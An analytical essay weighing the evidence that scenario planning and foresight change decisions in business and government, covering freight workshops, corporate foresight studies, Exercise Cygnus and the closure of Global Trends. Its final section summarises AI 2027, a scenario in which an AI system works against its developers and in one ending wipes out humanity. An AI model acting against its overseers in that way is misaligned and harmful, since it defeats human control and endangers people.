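The cell labels follow the rule Phadnis and colleagues used to analyse their votes. A proposal counts as useful if it gets at least a third of the points, which is an even share among three proposals, and if its share of the points is at least three times its share of the vetoes. It counts as wasteful if the reverse is true. General education just misses the threshold for useful in Stalled Progress, but it is still robust because it is useful in the other three scenarios and wasteful in none.

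The government could fund general education now and drop the college. It might fund the tool courses one year at a time and watch how quickly the tools change. Adding up the points to get a single ranking would be less helpful, because it would put the tool courses second and hide that they are wasteful in half the scenarios.

The labels also depend heavily on which scenarios the organisers include. If they had left out the two with fast AI progress, the tool courses would have been useful in every remaining scenario and would have been labelled robust. The method also gives each scenario equal weight, however likely it is. And because everyone has only 100 points to share out, a decent proposal can score badly just because another is very good.

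### Many judgments changed, but average confidence did not

Before the freight workshops, researchers had tested scenarios mostly on students. Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment. Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as profit margins. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, meaning they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts 50 years ahead, such as the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read scenarios were more confident than a control group. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios made students less sensitive to how a choice was worded, and that the students rated their own decisions as better.

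The two results on confidence conflict, which matters because people often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. The results might differ because the students in Schoemaker's experiment knew more about the subject. That experiment also had no control group, so the two designs aren't directly comparable.

Experts at the Washington State workshop judged investments before the workshop and again after seeing several scenarios. In 343 cases, an expert gave a clear yes or no on the same investment both times. In 189 of those cases (55%), the expert changed the recommendation, the level of confidence, or both. At the port, 198 of 285 judgments changed (69%). Average confidence there, on a scale where 1 means certain, went from 0.811 to 0.814.

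Overall confidence barely changed because individual changes cancelled out. In Washington State, experts gave their top level of confidence to 158 judgments before the workshop and 157 afterwards. Between the two counts, 51 judgments dropped from that level and 50 rose to it. Five experts who had been highly certain that the state should invest in cargo airports in its western half became less certain or turned against the idea. Six others moved to the highest level of support for investing in the Columbia and Snake river waterways.

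More than half of the judgments changed, but many of the changes were probably small. Experts changed their confidence in 161 of the 343 cases, and reversed a recommendation without changing their confidence in only 28 others. Some of the 161 will have included reversals as well, but many were probably a step along a four-point scale, such as from "highly certain" to "somewhat certain". The port questionnaire used a seven-point scale, which picks up smaller changes, so its higher percentage doesn't show that the second workshop had more effect.

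Judgments also shifted modestly against spending. In Washington State, yes recommendations fell from 274 to 249. The experts may have learned something about the weaker projects, but the rules also required everyone to name at least one wasteful investment, and that alone could make people more critical.

### The effect of a single scenario

Experts took the first posttest before lunch, when they had worked through only one scenario. At the port, 288 of 404 judgments (71%) had already changed by then, so most of the change didn't depend on comparing scenarios.

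Judgments that changed tended to shift toward what the group had found in its scenario. Overall, 47% of changed judgments became more favourable and 53% less favourable. When the group had found the investment useful, 63% became more favourable and over a third less favourable. When it had found the investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable.

Experts were less likely to change judgments they had been certain about. In both workshops, about 36% of the judgments made with the highest confidence changed after one scenario, compared with about seven in ten of the other judgments in Washington State. Confident people may discount a story that contradicts them. But part of the difference comes from the scale, because an expert who is already certain that a port needs a new terminal can't choose a higher rating.

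Participants answered a questionnaire about what the agency should do over the next 30 years, and the scenario described only one way those years might go. Spending a morning with that one vivid scenario still shifted their general advice towards it. This gives anyone who briefs officials with a single scenario reason for caution as well as encouragement, since a misleading scenario would presumably work just as well. Phadnis and colleagues conclude more mildly that scenarios should be relevant to the decision.

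### A preference for keeping options open

At the federal transport department, the researchers tested whether several scenarios would make experts prefer flexible plans. They asked 27 experts how the government should invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. Each expert chose among four approaches. The least flexible was to fund and build specific projects immediately, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and choose projects later.

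Support for the least flexible approach fell from 65% of the answers to 50% after the workshop. Support for the third approach, which gave money to particular regions without naming projects, rose from 12% to 23%. Support for the most flexible approach rose from 7% to 11%, a change just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

This is the most practical finding of the three workshops, because a shift towards flexibility could alter how an agency writes its budget. It should be discounted somewhat, though, because the questionnaire identified which approaches were more flexible and the participants had just spent a day hearing that the future was uncertain, so many could have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for. The 351 answers also came from only 27 people. An expert who favours flexibility will probably choose it for several types of infrastructure, so a statistical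 test that treats those answers as independent overstates the strength of the evidence.

The flexible choice isn't always better, because money set aside for a region repairs nothing until someone chooses specific projects. Half of the answers still favoured specific projects, perhaps because American civil engineers had recently graded much of the country's infrastructure as poor and the experts thought it needed work in any future.

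### What the missing control group leaves open

The agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited, so the researchers could not hold a day without scenarios for half of the experts. As a result, they can't separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of everything else that happened.

An ordinary meeting about the same projects might have changed as many judgments. The experts spent hours discussing investments with well-informed people from other parts of the freight business. They heard colleagues explain their votes, and may have learned facts about a port or a rail line that were unrelated to 2037.

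The experts also answered the same questions more than once. People who fill in a long questionnaire twice, several days apart, change some answers for no particular reason. Such random changes would raise about as many judgments as they lowered and leave the average where it was, much like the 51 drops and 50 rises in Washington State. Experts who learned different lessons could also produce these figures. The shift by five experts against cargo airports looks less like chance, but the researchers picked that example and don't report how many experts shifted in favor.

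The evidence on single scenarios is somewhat stronger, because random inconsistency wouldn't make judgments follow the scenario. The researchers assigned experts to scenarios at random, so the groups' membership is unlikely to explain the differences between them. But the group's own votes determined whether an investment counted as useful. An expert who had just put chips on a project in front of a dozen peers and heard them praise it had social reasons to support it on the questionnaire too. The answers were anonymous, which should reduce that pressure but not remove it.

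The workshops seem to have changed some judgments in a sensible direction, but it is unclear how much of the change the scenarios caused. The evidence is still better than the testimonials most organisers collect, because the researchers recorded what people thought beforehand.

### From advice to investment

The experts were not accountable for their recommendations, and the port would bear the loss if it built the wrong terminal. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they studied a single use of scenarios and don't know how long the effect lasted. An expert who became less supportive of cargo airports after the workshop might have returned to their original view a month later.

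The two articles also don't report whether Washington State spent less on airports or more on waterways than it otherwise would have, or whether the federal department wrote more flexible budgets. An agency could collect several hundred revised judgments and still fund the projects it had already planned. The workshops show a change in advice, which comes before a change in a decision and is easier to achieve.

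*Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) examines the role of scenarios in real investment decisions, using documents and interviews to trace Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016. Shell had a licence for two fields off the island of Sakhalin, one mainly oil and the other mainly gas. After Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, it had to decide whether to invest a very large sum in the gas field. Its scenarios had missed some major events, but they had described a future in which gas mattered more than oil, control of pipelines and other transport was valuable, and the Russian government interfered more. Vecchiato argues that managers who had absorbed these ideas noticed changes sooner and responded faster than those at other foreign companies. Shell went ahead with the investment, and in 2009 it became the first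 foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia.

These managers were spending Shell's own money and used scenarios for years, neither of which the freight workshops could cover. But the case has no pretest and no comparison company that considered the same gas field without scenarios. The interviewees included Shell's scenario planners and senior managers, who had reasons to remember the scenarios as useful. Shell already held the licence and a growing share of the project, and it might have developed the field without the scenarios.

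## Do companies that build foresight into strategy perform better?

A comparison of many companies over several years should be stronger evidence than the single case of Shell's gas investment in Russia, because one company's luck would matter less. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018), the best-known attempt, reported that well-prepared companies were 33% more profitable than average and that their market value grew 200% more.

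René Rohrbeck, a professor of strategy at Aarhus University in Denmark, had earlier worked on foresight at Deutsche Telekom. Menes Kum was a manager at the consultancy Deloitte. They suggested that shareholders could use the preparedness measure to hold managers to account, and that governments could make it a formal requirement, so it matters how reliable the figures are.

### Matching foresight to need

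Rohrbeck and Kum expected foresight to help a company more when its business environment is hard to read, so they did not assume that more foresight is always better. They gave each company two scores, one for how much foresight it needed and one for how mature its foresight practices were.

The score for need came from ten questions about the company's environment. Some concerned its complexity, such as the number of competitors, and others its volatility, such as how predictable technological change was. The score for maturity came from 35 questions about three stages of work: noticing signs of change ("perceiving"), interpreting them, for example with scenarios ("prospecting"), and trying out responses such as prototypes or new ventures ("probing").

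Managers answered on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers for each part and converted the averages to levels from one to four. For example, an average of at least 2 but below 3 became level two. A company's need was the higher of its levels for complexity and volatility. Its maturity was the lowest of its levels for the three stages, on the principle that a process is only as strong as its weakest stage.

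A carmaker with few competitors but very unpredictable technology might be at level one for complexity and level four for volatility. Its need for foresight is then level four, the higher of the two. If its answers average 4.2 for perceiving, 3.4 for prospecting and 2.92 for probing, these round down to levels four, three and two, and its maturity is level two, the lowest of the three. Its maturity is two levels below its need, so the company is "in danger". If its manager had answered one of the twelve probing questions a point higher, the probing average would have reached 3 and the company would have been only "vulnerable".

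The table shows the four groups and their later results. Some of the figures come from *Corporate Foresight* (Rohrbeck, 2018), a set of lecture slides.

| Group | Foresight in 2008, compared with need | Average profitability, 2015 | Growth in market value, 2008 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Matches it | 16% | 75% |
| Vulnerable | One level short | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | Two or more levels short | 9% | −1% |
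| Neurotic | Exceeds it | 10% | −6% |
| All companies | | 12% | 25% |

A vigilant company doesn't necessarily do much foresight. In 2008, 36% of the companies were vigilant but only 29% had reached maturity level three or four, so at least about a fifth of the vigilant companies were at level one or two and didn't need more. The 33% therefore doesn't measure the return on doing more foresight. Taken at face value, the results for neurotic companies would even give some firms a reason to do less.

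Combining the two scores also makes it hard to separate the effect of a company's foresight from that of its circumstances. A company can be classed as in danger only if its need is at level three or four. The questions about need included how strongly recent changes, financial markets and the world economy affected the company. Managers answered them in the autumn of 2008, during the financial crisis, so companies badly exposed to the crisis were more likely to land in the danger group whatever their foresight. Rohrbeck and Kum regarded the combined score as a way to control for the environment, but comparing companies with the same need and different maturity would have done this better.

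### Where 33% and 200% come from

Both headline figures are relative differences. Vigilant companies' profits before interest, tax and depreciation averaged 16%, compared with 12% for all companies, a gap of 4 percentage points, or a third of 12. Their market value (the total value of their shares) grew by 75% over seven years, compared with 25%. That gap of 50 points is twice 25, which is where the figure of "200% higher growth" comes from.

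Suppose two companies were each worth €100 million in 2008. At those rates, the vigilant one would be worth €175 million in 2015 and the average one €125 million. The vigilant company would be worth 40% more, a large difference but much smaller than 200%.

Some people who repeat the figure leave out the word "growth", though Schrøder (2018) kept it in a news item for Aarhus University. In a World Economic Forum article, *Why corporate foresight matters according to research*, Fergnani and Woeffray (2023) wrote that vigilant firms had "a 200% higher market capitalization", which would make them worth three times as much as the average firm. They also described the study as covering close to 90 firms, about twice as many as the figure is based on.

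### How few companies there were

Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 companies to take part, and 135 did. They excluded 52 of these for incomplete or inconsistent answers, leaving 83. They found profitability data for 70, of which 42 were listed on a stock market and so had a market value. The researchers had looked for European multinationals that already practised foresight, so they had no comparison group of companies that did not.

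Their first test compared the most profitable 20% of companies in each industry in 2015 with the least profitable 20%. Vigilant companies made up 63% of the top group and 24% of the bottom group. The researchers treated any difference above 15 percentage points as significant, citing the practice of other descriptive studies, and did not run a statistical test of whether chance could explain it. They describe ten vigilant companies in the top group, which suggests that the group had sixteen companies. In a group that size, each company accounts for about six percentage points, so a difference of three companies is enough to exceed the threshold.

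The actual gap was 39 points. If the group of worst performers was about as large, a gap that wide would probably pass a conventional significance test, though not by much. The first test is therefore better evidence than it appears under the 15-point rule. It also compares companies with others in their own industry, which the simple averages of 16% and 12% don't appear to do.

The market-value figure is less reliable. If 25% is a simple average over the 42 companies, the averages for the four groups imply that at most sixteen companies were vigilant, and probably closer to ten. If there were ten, a single company whose value rose fivefold would account for 40 of the 75 percentage points. Rohrbeck and Kum report no medians or ranges that would show whether this happened.

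Companies also dropped out unevenly. About 30 of the original 83 were vigilant, but the percentages in a later test of which companies rose or fell within their industry are consistent with a group of only 20, so about a third of the vigilant companies were missing by then. If some of those ten went bankrupt or were taken over before 2015, they would have had no profits of their own to report that year, and the vigilant group's average would cover only the survivors.

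The self-ratings worry me less than they might seem to at first.

 

Managers in innovation, market research and foresight rated their own companies' practices in 2008, and some had reason to rate work they ran themselves generously. Inflated ratings are unlikely to explain the link with 2015 profits, because the managers could not have known those profits, which came from a separate financial database. But inflated ratings make it less clear whether the questionnaire measured foresight or a manager's general confidence in the company.

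### Recovery from a bad year

Rohrbeck and Kum also checked whether vigilant companies were already ahead in 2008. They found instead that the best performers that year were, on average, less well prepared than the worst performers. They called this an "odd finding" and suggested that successful companies had seen no need to prepare. They cited research by Chen (2008) that companies expecting disappointing returns spend more on research and development (R&D).

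This matters because companies that have an unusually bad year tend to do better later, whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A company that normally makes 12% might make 6% in a year when a product fails, and its most likely result seven years later is closer to 12% than to 6%. If vigilant companies were more likely than others to have had a bad 2008, many of them would have improved without foresight.

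The test of movement within industries is especially vulnerable to this. Of the 20 vigilant companies, eight (40%) rose to a higher performance group, eleven stayed and one fell, while only 9% of the other companies rose. But companies in the top group can't rise and those in the bottom group can't fall, so the companies that started lower had more room to improve. Growth in market value has a similar problem, because it depends on how depressed the share price was in 2008.

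Regression to the mean can't fully explain the vigilant companies' results. It should bring weak companies back towards the average, but these companies ended up above it, at 16% compared with 12%. The lead could be due to foresight, chance, the loss of failed companies from the sample or other things the companies did after a bad year. For example, given Chen's finding, a company that responded to poor results by improving its foresight may also have increased its R&D spending.

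Rohrbeck and Kum argue that the time lag supports their reading. If well-run companies simply had both good foresight and good profits, the two should have gone together in 2008 as well. They didn't, and the positive link appeared only after seven years, about when the authors thought foresight would raise profits. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that good management explains both, but not to the objection about recovery, since companies recovering from a poor 2008 would show the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare vigilant companies with others that had similar profits in 2008. Rohrbeck and Kum recommend that future studies use larger samples and control for past performance, R&D, investment and ownership.

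The researchers also looked for signs of how foresight had helped. One carmaker had linked its foresight to strategy, R&D and marketing, and was early to enter car-sharing and hybrid motors. A chemicals supplier that earned 40% of its revenue from graphite electrodes failed to foresee that they would become a cheap commodity, and lost much of its market share. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers chose companies whose results fitted the prediction. Examining the vigilant company that fell and the poorly prepared ones that rose would have been a harder test.

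### An earlier British study

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared companies in two British industries, water and information technology. According to Phadnis and colleagues, companies that used scenario planning tended to have faster growth, higher return on capital and higher profitability, but the study's design could not rule out that companies that were already stronger were more likely to use scenarios.

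Scenario planning is expensive, so financially strong companies are quite likely to do more of it. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, describe it as an activity for financially solid companies. They call the British results "tenuous at best" because of the small sample and many uncontrolled variables, and note that performance was worse on some non-financial measures. In a review of 137 articles, they found only one other study of scenario planning and company performance, based on interviews with managers at nine companies.

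Comparing companies can mislead if they started from different positions. In the British study, the companies that took up scenarios may have been the ones that were already strong, while in Rohrbeck and Kum's sample, the weaker companies were better prepared. Few researchers have the data to correct for such differences. Phadnis and colleagues point out that companies often keep their strategy methods private, which makes it hard to follow many of them over time.

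### Larger surveys since 2020

More recent surveys cover more companies but don't solve this problem. The largest, of executives at 500 organisations, is by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on strategy. Backler and Iny, of BCG, reported in early 2026 that moving from standard to more advanced foresight was "associated with" 5% higher financial performance. The executives reported both their foresight and their advantage over competitors, so a confident executive could have rated both highly. The 5% figure is much lower than the 33% one, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

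Rohrbeck's slides, *Institutionalizing Strategic Foresight* (2024), describe a 2023 survey of more than 300 organisations. The survey used a revised measure of how much foresight a company needs, based on its strategy as well as its environment. Rohrbeck now calls the "neurotic" companies "hyper-vigilant". But the slides still base the claim that prepared organisations do better financially on the seven-year study that began in 2008.

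Schwarz and Kleine surveyed 400 senior executives at Forbes Global 2000 companies for *Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight* (2025). Almost all of them thought foresight was highly effective for understanding customers' needs (98%) and finding new customers (99%). Because the answers were nearly unanimous, they can't help explain why some companies outperform others. The answers about use are more informative, with 81% of companies using foresight to set goals but only 43% using it for adaptive, long-term strategic planning.

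*What Companies that Excel at Strategic Foresight Do Differently* (Backler, Iny and Turner) likewise reports that most companies' foresight exercises are simple and patchy, or rarely change decisions. An exercise that changes no decision is unlikely to raise profits, so researchers who want to explain a link between foresight and performance would need to record which decisions each company's foresight changed, as well as how sophisticated it was.

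## Why does foresight inside government often go unused?

A ministry has no profits or share price, so researchers can't test its foresight the way Rohrbeck and Kum tested companies' foresight. Instead, researchers have mostly asked whether officials used the work at all. In a 2009 review for the European Environment Agency, a RAND team found little compelling evidence for the larger claims about scenarios in companies or governments.

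The finding reflected missing research more than failed scenarios. Only a handful of studies had tested those claims in a laboratory, and fewer still in working organisations. The reviewers found no study that had gone back to an organisation later to check whether its scenarios had led to more robust strategies. They thought the theory was credible and that scenarios had apparently worked in some of the cases. The review was a quick survey and is now 17 years old. But according to SOIF's *Developing foresight ecosystems*, Britain's Government Office for Science later also found only limited evidence on the impact of foresight, mostly case studies of single projects or units.

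The reviewers also gave reasons why scenarios fail in government. Government planners may not know who their client is, whereas company planners usually do. A scenario about water pollution, for example, concerns the ministries for farming, health, housing and finance, which have different and legitimate aims, and none of them is responsible for the whole problem. Each department plans for its own part, which makes this worse. Short-term pressure is another reason, and the reviewers warned that long-term thinking can't provide a technical fix for an organisation already driven by short-term concerns.

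Their summary adds that scenarios have less impact if they identify threats with no workable response. This is plausible, since an official gains little by telling a minister about a danger that the department can't reduce. But the claim rests on a single study of private-sector managers, by Hodgkinson and Wright, and the summary presents it as a general result.

### A Finnish agency studies its own foresight

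Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, has about 8,200 employees and pays out pensions, housing allowances and sickness benefits. Since 2023, around 50 of them have belonged to "foresight cells". The cells write "phenomenon cards" about changes that might affect the agency, some with policy recommendations, and regularly present their findings to the eleven-member management team that makes the decisions.

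*How does foresight create impact?* (Oinonen, 2025), a master's thesis, examined the effects of foresight work at Kela, Finland's social insurance agency. Of the 13 people interviewed, all involved in the work, nine said it improved collaboration and eight described personal benefits, such as a broader view of their own job. Only five mentioned benefits for Kela's strategy. Nine thought the management team was committed to foresight, but much of their evidence was that managers had given staff time for it. Interviewees said that urgent matters often took precedence and that they couldn't see whether managers used the findings. One said the whole process was only a "nice-to-have" if managers didn't use foresight in their decisions.

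Four of the eleven managers answered a questionnaire. They strongly agreed that foresight was important to their work, and most said it had given them concrete support for decisions. They disagreed about whether the information arrived at the right time and in a useful form. Oinonen concluded that any direct effect on strategic decisions was hard to establish.

There were some signs that Kela used the foresight. One interviewee had given the Director General a card with the recommendations for meetings with ministers, and others said foresight had helped the agency prepare a proposal for a simpler social insurance model, but the thesis doesn't establish what Kela would have proposed without it. Kela's foresight staff arranged the interviews and met Oinonen every week, which probably made the results more favourable to foresight. The finding that foresight had little effect on decisions is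 therefore fairly credible, although only four managers answered, so the study may also have missed real effects.

Most interviewees wanted Kela to look three to five years ahead, which would suit the four-year cycle of Finnish government programmes and make its foresight easier to use. But the Government Office for Science generally recommends looking ten to twenty years ahead. An agency that shortens its horizon can narrow its impact gap, but partly by giving up on the long term.

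### Exercise Cygnus

Kela's managers received cards about gradual changes, which are easy to put off addressing. Exercise Cygnus is a harder test of whether taking part leads to action, because it gave the British government a list of specific failings about three years before a real pandemic. In October 2016, officials spent three days responding to a simulated outbreak of deadly influenza. Cygnus closely resembled a tabletop exercise, a facilitated session in which participants play decision makers facing an unfolding scenario. According to *Lloyd*, Peters's news story in the local government magazine *The MJ*, the final report found British preparedness "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

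The exercise produced 22 lessons, and at first the government seemed to take them seriously. A Cabinet-level committee set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on them by 2018. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), the committee did not meet again after February 2017. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and then not until 23 January 2020. In June 2020, officials still listed 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete. They had drafted an emergency bill and done some of the work on managing excess deaths, but had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care or updated the 2011 pandemic strategy.

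Scotland did somewhat better, with eight of the 22 incomplete when Covid-19 arrived. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the UK count comes from several months into the pandemic and "incomplete" can mean anything from untouched to nearly finished. Still, the amount of action after the same exercise varied between administrations, so it depends on more than the quality of the exercise.

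Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted that this caused delay but concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Moving staff between emergencies was routine. Since 2009, at least 32 emergencies involving the Cabinet Office had forced officials to reset their priorities. Officials will nearly always put a flood or a political crisis this week ahead of a pandemic that might come in ten years, unless someone protects the staff preparing for the pandemic.

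Ministers defended Yellowhammer by saying it helped with Covid-19 too. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, and had learned more about its supply chains. The Inquiry also heard that stocks of critical medicines had grown. This is a fair defence and a good argument for robust options, because spare staff and medicines can help in many emergencies, including ones officials didn't prepare for.

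Setting up a board also made it easier to believe that somebody was dealing with the problem. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry he had been reassured because there was a structure with resources to make the work happen. Ministers had little else to go on, because officials used jargon and euphemism that disguised unfinished tasks. The Inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become an end in themselves. Much the same problems, such as weak testing capacity and overstretched social care, had come up repeatedly in exercises since 2003, so identifying them again in another exercise was unlikely to help.

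Many of the people who would have to act in a pandemic took no part in Cygnus and didn't learn its results. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and others, took part. The Local Government Association didn't obtain the Cygnus report until 2020, after another body went to court. It didn't learn until 2022 about Exercise Alice, a 2016 rehearsal for an outbreak of a dangerous infectious disease. Looking back, the association's chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the Inquiry that local planning would have changed if councils had known quarantine might be important.

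The government could have completed all 22 lessons from Cygnus and still lacked a plan for much of what it did during Covid-19. Cygnus gave participants no opportunity to test whether they could stop the virus spreading in the first place, and no exercise in any of the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. When Covid-19 came, the government virtually abandoned its influenza strategy. The Inquiry judged that the UK would have been far better prepared if ministers had overseen the work properly and officials had acted on past exercises. This is probably right for social care and protective equipment.

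American planners had a similar problem. According to the European Environment Agency's reviewers, a US commission that warned before 2001 of a huge terrorist attack examined 20 national security scenario studies and found that they all tended to extend current concerns into the future. If scenarios are too narrow, even following them closely helps only a little.

Cygnus can't show how often exercises fail, because it is a single case and public inquiries investigate disasters rather than exercises whose lessons officials carried out. It does show that direct participation, a clear list of lessons and a board to oversee them are not enough to ensure that officials act on what an exercise teaches.

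### Five elements of a working system

To address such failures, the OECD proposes building a whole system around foresight. Monteiro and Dal Borgo identify five elements this system needs, and the table compares them with the evidence.

| Element | What it involves | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and mandate | Senior people who want the work, and a body responsible for it | Case evidence for demand, such as the British flood and obesity projects; a mandate alone achieved little after Cygnus |
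| Capabilities and skills | Staff who can do foresight and managers who can use it | Mostly judgment; Kela's staff reported learning, which is not evidence of changed decisions |
| Institutional arrangements | Lasting units, laws and careers, with a direct link to policymakers | Mostly judgment, based on descriptions of how countries organise the work |
| Embeddedness in policymaking | A regular place in how officials prepare and test policy | Case evidence, and the changed judgments in the American freight workshops, which had no control group |
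| Feedback and learning loops | Regular reactions from users, which practitioners use to improve the work | Mostly judgment; Kela's staff wanted more feedback, but that doesn't show it would increase uptake |

Demand and embeddedness have the best support, though even for these the evidence comes from cases that differed in many ways at once. Monteiro and Dal Borgo acknowledge this and describe their proposals as hypotheses to test and, if necessary, criticise. They wrote the paper for a project with the Portuguese government, which arranged meetings with foresight units in Spain, Lithuania, Flanders, Finland and Germany. People who run such units know a lot about what gets in their way, but are less well placed to judge whether governments without foresight units make worse decisions.

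The School of International Futures (SOIF), an organisation that advises governments on foresight, produced a similar list for the Government Office for Science: culture and behaviour, structures, people, and processes. SOIF started with 50 countries and studied eight that already use foresight throughout policymaking, including Canada, Finland and New Zealand. All eight had well-developed systems, so the comparison can't show which features led governments to use foresight, or whether countries that use little foresight share those features. The two lists also aren't independent, because a member of SOIF spoke at one of Monteiro and Dal Borgo's sessions and both teams relied heavily on practitioners.

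### Who has to reply?

Governments have put their permanent foresight work in different institutions. SOIF's *Using strategic foresight to support government* gives examples in the legislatures of Finland and Wales, and in the treasury and audit bodies of New Zealand and the United States. These arrangements differ in who receives the work and whether anyone has to respond to it.

| Country | Main arrangement | Who receives the work | Does anyone have to answer? |
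|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | A government report on the future in each parliamentary term | Parliament's Committee for the Future | Yes, the committee prepares a reply |
| Singapore | Centre for Strategic Futures, in the Prime Minister's Office | Mainly senior civil servants | No public reply |
| United Kingdom | Government Office for Science | Departments with an interest in the subject | No general duty |

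Finland has the clearest procedure for responding to foresight work, yet the OECD still found a considerable impact gap there. One likely reason is that members of parliament write the response, while ministries control most of the budgets and draft most of the laws. A committee can therefore debate a scenario thoroughly without any ministry changing its plans. Singapore's foresight centre is closer to decision makers, which should help, but outsiders can't easily tell whether those decision makers act on its work.

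In Britain, two reviews tried to bring horizon scanning closer to decisions. Sir Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, reviewed it for the government in 2013. His definition, which the Government Office for Science still uses, includes building responses into policymaking, so a scan that officials file away does not meet it. Day found that departments coordinated the work poorly, and he recommended stronger direction from the most senior civil servants. A year later, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said that the programme that followed did not involve ministers enough and that the Cabinet Office was making too little use of the expertise in the Government Office for Science.

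Both reviews were about who should run the work and who should see it. Better coordination may reduce duplication, but a department still has to use the results. The Government Office for Science now considers this when it chooses projects. According to its *Foresight projects*, staff ask whether a project could inform an upcoming government strategy and a significant, identifiable policy outcome. The flood and obesity projects would have passed easily. But staff may pass over important subjects that no department is working on yet, which are the ones most likely to surprise the government.

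How much foresight work achieves depends on more than choosing subjects well. In 2024, the futures team at Defra, the environment department, was still investigating how foresight affects policy (Watson, Liveley and colleagues, 2024).

The Covid-19 Inquiry went further than either review and recommended that governments be publicly accountable. It said they should hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. They should also publish a report within three months of any emergency exercise, and an action plan within six months that sets out who will do what. At least every three years, they should tell their legislatures which recommendations they have accepted or rejected and what progress they have made. In its reply to a later Inquiry report, the UK government promised to track its commitments on a dashboard.

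Officials already had a table of progress on the Cygnus lessons, yet most remained incomplete, so tracking alone is not enough. Publishing progress adds the chance that a council, a journalist or an opposition politician will notice a missed deadline and complain. This recommendation seems worth trying because it would cost little and addresses a failure the Inquiry documented in detail, but it has not yet been shown to work. It could also tempt officials to choose lessons that are easy to complete.

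### The end of Global Trends

A government can also stop using foresight by closing the unit that produces it. Every four or five years from 1997, the US intelligence community published *Global Trends*, a report on the next 15 to 20 years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the report, and cancelled the edition it had already drafted. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that she named the group in a letter to staff, as part of large cuts to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

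In a fact sheet explaining why it closed the group, ODNI claimed that the group had neglected its purpose and that members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. ODNI also claimed that the 2025 draft broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. Money doesn't seem to have been the main reason, since ODNI estimated the savings from changes to several other units but not from closing this one.

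Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, denied that the Global Trends reports had ever pursued a political agenda and said the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change without them. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told *The New York Times* that material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* argues that hardly any other intelligence product was as detached from current policy debates, because the reports looked far ahead and identified problems without proposing solutions.

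ODNI's case is weak as it stands, because the fact sheet gives no example of a broken standard, and disagreeing with a president's priorities isn't an analytical error. A report on the next twenty years would be of little use if it could never suggest that a current policy might go badly. The critics' evidence is also limited, because Sullivan was defending work done under an administration he had served in, and the good record of earlier editions doesn't establish what was in the 2025 draft.

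The detachment that *The National Interest* praises may also have left the group vulnerable. If a department had relied on *Global Trends* for its budget or next strategy, its officials would have had a reason to defend the group. ODNI still produces the annual threat assessment that Congress requires by law, but the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the next year.

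Other American foresight offices also shrank. The Federal Foresight Advocacy Alliance identified 33 federal organisations that practised formal foresight in 2024 or 2025. One of its founders, Kara Cunzeman, said in Federal News Network's *When government stops looking ahead, risks multiply* (2026) that about 73% of them, or roughly 24, had lost funding, staff or influence, and that several had closed. The alliance campaigns for foresight and found many of the offices through personal contacts. It also reported that some had grown, and Cunzeman thought part of the decline was a normal result of a new administration concentrating on the near term.

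When an interviewer asked another founder, Robin Champ, for an example of foresight affecting an agency's long-term strategy, Champ chose the Coast Guard's Project Evergreen, which has produced scenarios for over two decades. As evidence, Champ said that all five of its 2005 scenarios sounded a little like 2020 or 2021. The interview includes no example of the Coast Guard acting differently because of them.

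## Who do published scenarios about advanced AI reach?

The Coast Guard writes Project Evergreen for its own use, but the best-known scenarios about advanced AI mostly come from people outside government, who publish them online without knowing who will read them. Some very senior people have read them, but it is much harder to find anything those readers did differently afterwards.

### AI 2027 and its readers

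AI 2027, a website published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models and tries to catch up. When OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the people in charge press on because China is close behind, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, they restrict Agent-4, build a safer replacement and still keep their lead.

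The main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the others, including Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who had run a group that advised American policymakers. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped as a part-time volunteer.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI 2027 was a "scenario forecast". It made specific predictions so that other people would say publicly where they disagreed and anyone could check later who had been right. It had no client and wasn't written for a particular decision.

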